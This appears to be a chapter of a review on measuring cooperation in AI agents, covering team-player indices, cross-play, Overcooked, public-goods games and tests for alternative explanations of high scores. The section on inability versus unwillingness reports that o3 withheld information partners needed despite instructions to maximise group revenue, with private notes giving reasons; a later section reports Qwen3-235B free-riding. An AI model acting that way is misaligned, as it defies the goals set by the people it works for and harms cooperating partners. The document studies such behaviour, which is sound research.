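A good cook raises the score of almost any kitchen team, even if they ignore everyone else. To measure what people add to a team beyond their own ability, Weidmann and Deming (2021) ran what amounts to a cross-play experiment with humans in *Team Players*. They first tested people alone on three kinds of problem: memorising words, images and stories, finding the maximum of an unknown function, and completing patterns of shapes. They then randomly assigned people to teams of three to solve new versions of the same problems. The analysis covers 255 people, each in up to four of the 343 teams.

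Weidmann and Deming predicted each team's score from its members' individual results. A person's team-player index is:

team-player index = the average of (team's score − predicted score) over the person's teams

If three of a person's teams finish 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points above their predictions and the fourth finishes 0.1 below, the person's index is the average, 0.125. One team wouldn't be enough, because a good result might come from that particular combination of people. Even with four teams, each person's index is noisy, so the analysis focuses on how much people differ overall.

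A person one standard deviation higher in this contribution raised a team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 per cent of the effect of individual skill at the task. Randomly reshuffling people among teams produced a spread this large less than 3 per cent of the time. Without the adjustment for individual skill, the figure was 0.24, so individual skill accounted for roughly half of people's apparent contribution. The index had almost no correlation with IQ (0.045) and a modest correlation (0.156) with scores on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

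The evidence that this skill carries over to a new task is weaker. Weidmann and Deming held back a code-breaking problem, which 85 teams solved. Teams with a higher average index did better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.185). An unplanned comparison did find a significant difference between teams with and without at least one very good team player.

The method transfers easily to AI agents when the task has a single-player version. The evaluator tests every agent alone, predicts each pair's score from the two solo scores, and averages the difference between each agent's actual and predicted scores over many partners. Mazes and the other problems in *The Collaboration Tax* have single-player versions, but some Overcooked kitchens, such as Forced Coordination, don't.

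### Inability and unwillingness to help

An agent may fail its partners because it doesn't know how to help, or because it doesn't help even though it knows how. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to separate these two causes. In their test, ten agents each have two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces of information that other agents may hold. A public list shows which agents hold each piece. Agents can send a piece without penalty and keep a copy, and the instructions tell everyone to maximise the group's revenue. Over 20 rounds, a simple script that asks for everything it needs and answers every request completes about 204 tasks.

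Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. The agents mainly had to answer requests when the system made them all, and had to ask for the right pieces and hand in finished tasks when the system did all the answering. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the script's total.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
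| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly on their own, but for opposite reasons. o3 could do its own part almost perfectly and didn't send others what they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily and was poor at asking and finishing. More practice at the task might help Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it wouldn't obviously help o3.

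Yadav and colleagues say that models like o3 actively withhold information. Two other findings support this. The models' private notes contained explicit reasons for withholding, and a small bonus for sharing improved their results. But o3-mini doesn't fit this explanation well. In ordinary games it answered about 95 per cent of requests, yet its score fell by two-thirds when the system began making the requests. The system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have coped badly with so many requests. A low score in the middle column can therefore also reflect inability.

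Newer models have replaced those in the table. All ten agents were copies of one model, so this isn't cross-play, but the design would work just as well with mixed teams. If two agents do badly together, an evaluator can script one agent's requests or answers and see whether the score recovers.

### Adjusting to partners and following a habit

An agent that cooperates out of habit can get excellent scores without adjusting its behavior. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in a game where six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. A fair share is 2 per round. When p is below one half, the group does best on average if nobody contributes.

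In self-play, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite looked ideal because they reached the target in every game, but they also contributed 20 units each when p was zero and there was nothing to protect. Huynh and colleagues then seated each model with five scripted partners and found the best response by checking every possible sequence of ten moves. Contributing nothing is best when the partners never contribute, because one player can't reach the target alone, and also when they always contribute 4, because they reach it without help. No model consistently contributed nothing in these cases. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response happened to be the fair share.

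The models responded to their partners. For four of the five, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, while the risk explained almost none. For a perfect player, the risk would explain half. Not every early contribution was a mistake, because the models didn't know that their partners followed a script. Contributions made after the result was certain were clearer errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made almost none, whereas Grok 4.20 gave another 16 units on average to a pool that its partners had already filled. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of these errors may be due to bad arithmetic.

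A habit that works among copies of one model can fail when a single partner is different. When one Qwen3-235B played with five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group reached its target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the Gemini players had each given exactly their share, which left no margin to make up the difference.

Evaluators can measure directly how an agent adjusts to a partner by watching its behavior. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares how much risk the same agents take for a larger reward when they forage alone and in pairs. In pairs, cautious agents became bolder and bold agents became more cautious, as people do. Some of this change would appear by chance, because an agent that was unusually bold in one set of games will tend to be less bold in the next. Pairing the same agent with a bold partner in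 some games and a cautious one in others would remove that problem.

Goel and colleagues separately measured whether an agent identified its partner's current job and whether it then chose a helpful job itself. In the Open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent identified the partner's job about equally often (79 and 78 per cent of cases). But when ProAgent had identified it correctly, it still chose or continued an unhelpful job 41 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for BayesBeliefAgent. A higher reward does not always mean more helpful choices. With one group of partners, ProAgent scored 388 and BayesBeliefAgent 337, although BayesBeliefAgent chose helpful jobs more often. The measure of helpfulness depends on Goel and colleagues' own list of which jobs go well together.

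### Carrying over to other tasks

The same players can rank in much the same order when the game changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, had 12 combinations of model and software play 480 three-player matches across ten strategy board games, including Splendor, Azul and Carcassonne. For each game, they compared the players' ranking in that game with their ranking across the other nine. On average, 84 per cent of pairs of players were in the same order in both rankings, and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.66. Tau ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 depending on the game left out.

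The overall ranking still hides large differences between types of game. GPT-5.6 Terra finished above 50 per cent of its opponents overall, but above 75 per cent in three games about building an economy and only 37 per cent in three games about arranging pieces.

More importantly, the skill that carried over may not be social. The players can only make moves, not talk or negotiate. In a separate set of matches, a search program that simulates many possible continuations and uses no language model finished above 45 per cent of its opponents. That was a higher figure than five of the 12 language-model players achieved. Good planning would explain the agreement between games just as well as social skill would. Rankings can shift much more when tasks call for different social skills, as they did between the types of negotiation in PieArena.

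There is better evidence of a link between varied tasks and new partners in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, by Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025). Most training methods for new partners vary the partner and keep the task fixed. Cross-Environment Cooperation does the opposite. The agent plays only with itself, but in a new environment each time, and the training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

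the average of J(π, π) in environment m, over all environments m

Jha and colleagues explain the idea with a small game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and must enter different green squares. As in the cat-or-dog game, ordinary self-play settles on an arbitrary code, such as "red goes up and blue goes down" or the reverse. An agent trained with varied partners can learn to go wherever the other player doesn't, but it fails if the squares move. When the squares and starting positions change every game, a fixed code is useless from the start. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout left out of their training, where a perfect responder would score 0.955.

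In Overcooked, some agents trained in kitchens generated from more than 10¹⁷ possibilities, excluding the five standard ones. They still had higher cross-play scores in those five kitchens than agents trained there by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T. In 100 other kitchens where none of the agents had trained, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero. When the agents from the generated kitchens received extra training in a single kitchen, their cross-play improved there but got worse in the 100 new ones.

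Jha and colleagues recognised that agents from different seeds might do well together only because they share a habit, such as walking clockwise, so they also paired agents from different algorithms. They used the scores to simulate a population in which successful methods spread, and it moved towards Cross-Environment Cooperation or its version with extra training. This helps address the concern about shared habits, but a method can also take over such a population because its agents do very well with each other once they are common. In a less favourable comparison by Kang and colleagues, Cross-Environment Cooperation had a clearly lower cross-play average than Fictitious Co-Play, though a single kitchen strongly affected those averages.

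At best, the method shows that skills transfer from one kitchen to another under the same rules, but not that an agent that learned to keep out of a cook's way could also bargain or tell when a partner was lying.

### Other explanations for a high score

Before crediting an agent with social skill, an evaluator can test for simpler explanations.

| What may have raised the score | Test |
|---|---|
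| Ability at the task | Score the agent alone, or with a partner that does nothing |
| Conventions shared with the partners | Use partners from other methods, programmers or developers |
| Exploiting weak or generous partners | Record the partners' rewards, and add strong partners and ones that retaliate |
| A fixed cooperative habit | Change the partners or the incentives so that the habit stops paying |

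In a game like Overcooked, an easy way to test whether an agent cooperates is to pair it with a partner that does nothing. If the agent delivers ten soups with an active partner and nine with an inactive one, it was hardly cooperating with the active partner. The test isn't possible in kitchens where both players are needed to deliver a soup.

Shared conventions are a particular concern with language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that developers may train a model to work well with copies of itself, for example when one copy assigns jobs to others. It therefore counts a pair of copies as self-play and uses two different models for cross-play. The cross-implementation test by Wolski and colleagues serves the same purpose for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

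Exploitation is easy to miss because it can look like success. In the shared-pool game, a player who contributes less than a tablemate always has the higher expected payoff of the two, unless missing the target is certain to cost everyone everything. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents in which players copied whoever earned more. The simulation favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its tablemates. At a 90 per cent risk of disaster, groups chosen this way reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent for groups chosen at random. Ranking players by individual payoff would have rewarded the one that did the group most harm. Melting Pot exposes such players with a test that puts copies of the same agent in every seat.

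### When a narrow score is enough

Many buyers don't need an agent with general social competence. Suppose a warehouse has robots of type X and will keep them for years. If agent A scores 10 with them and agent B scores 5, the warehouse should choose A. Most of that difference is fit with those robots, which is what the warehouse wants. It doesn't matter whether A adjusts to its partners or merely shares a convention with them, or how A would do in a hospital. The warehouse can also check the assumption about the pool by testing A with its own robots.

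This reply is sound as long as the partners and the task stay the same. But a software update could make the robots behave more like Y, with which A scores only 2, and A's earlier score would not predict that drop. The warehouse would need to repeat the test after each update, or use an agent like B, which scores lower now but does about equally well with both.
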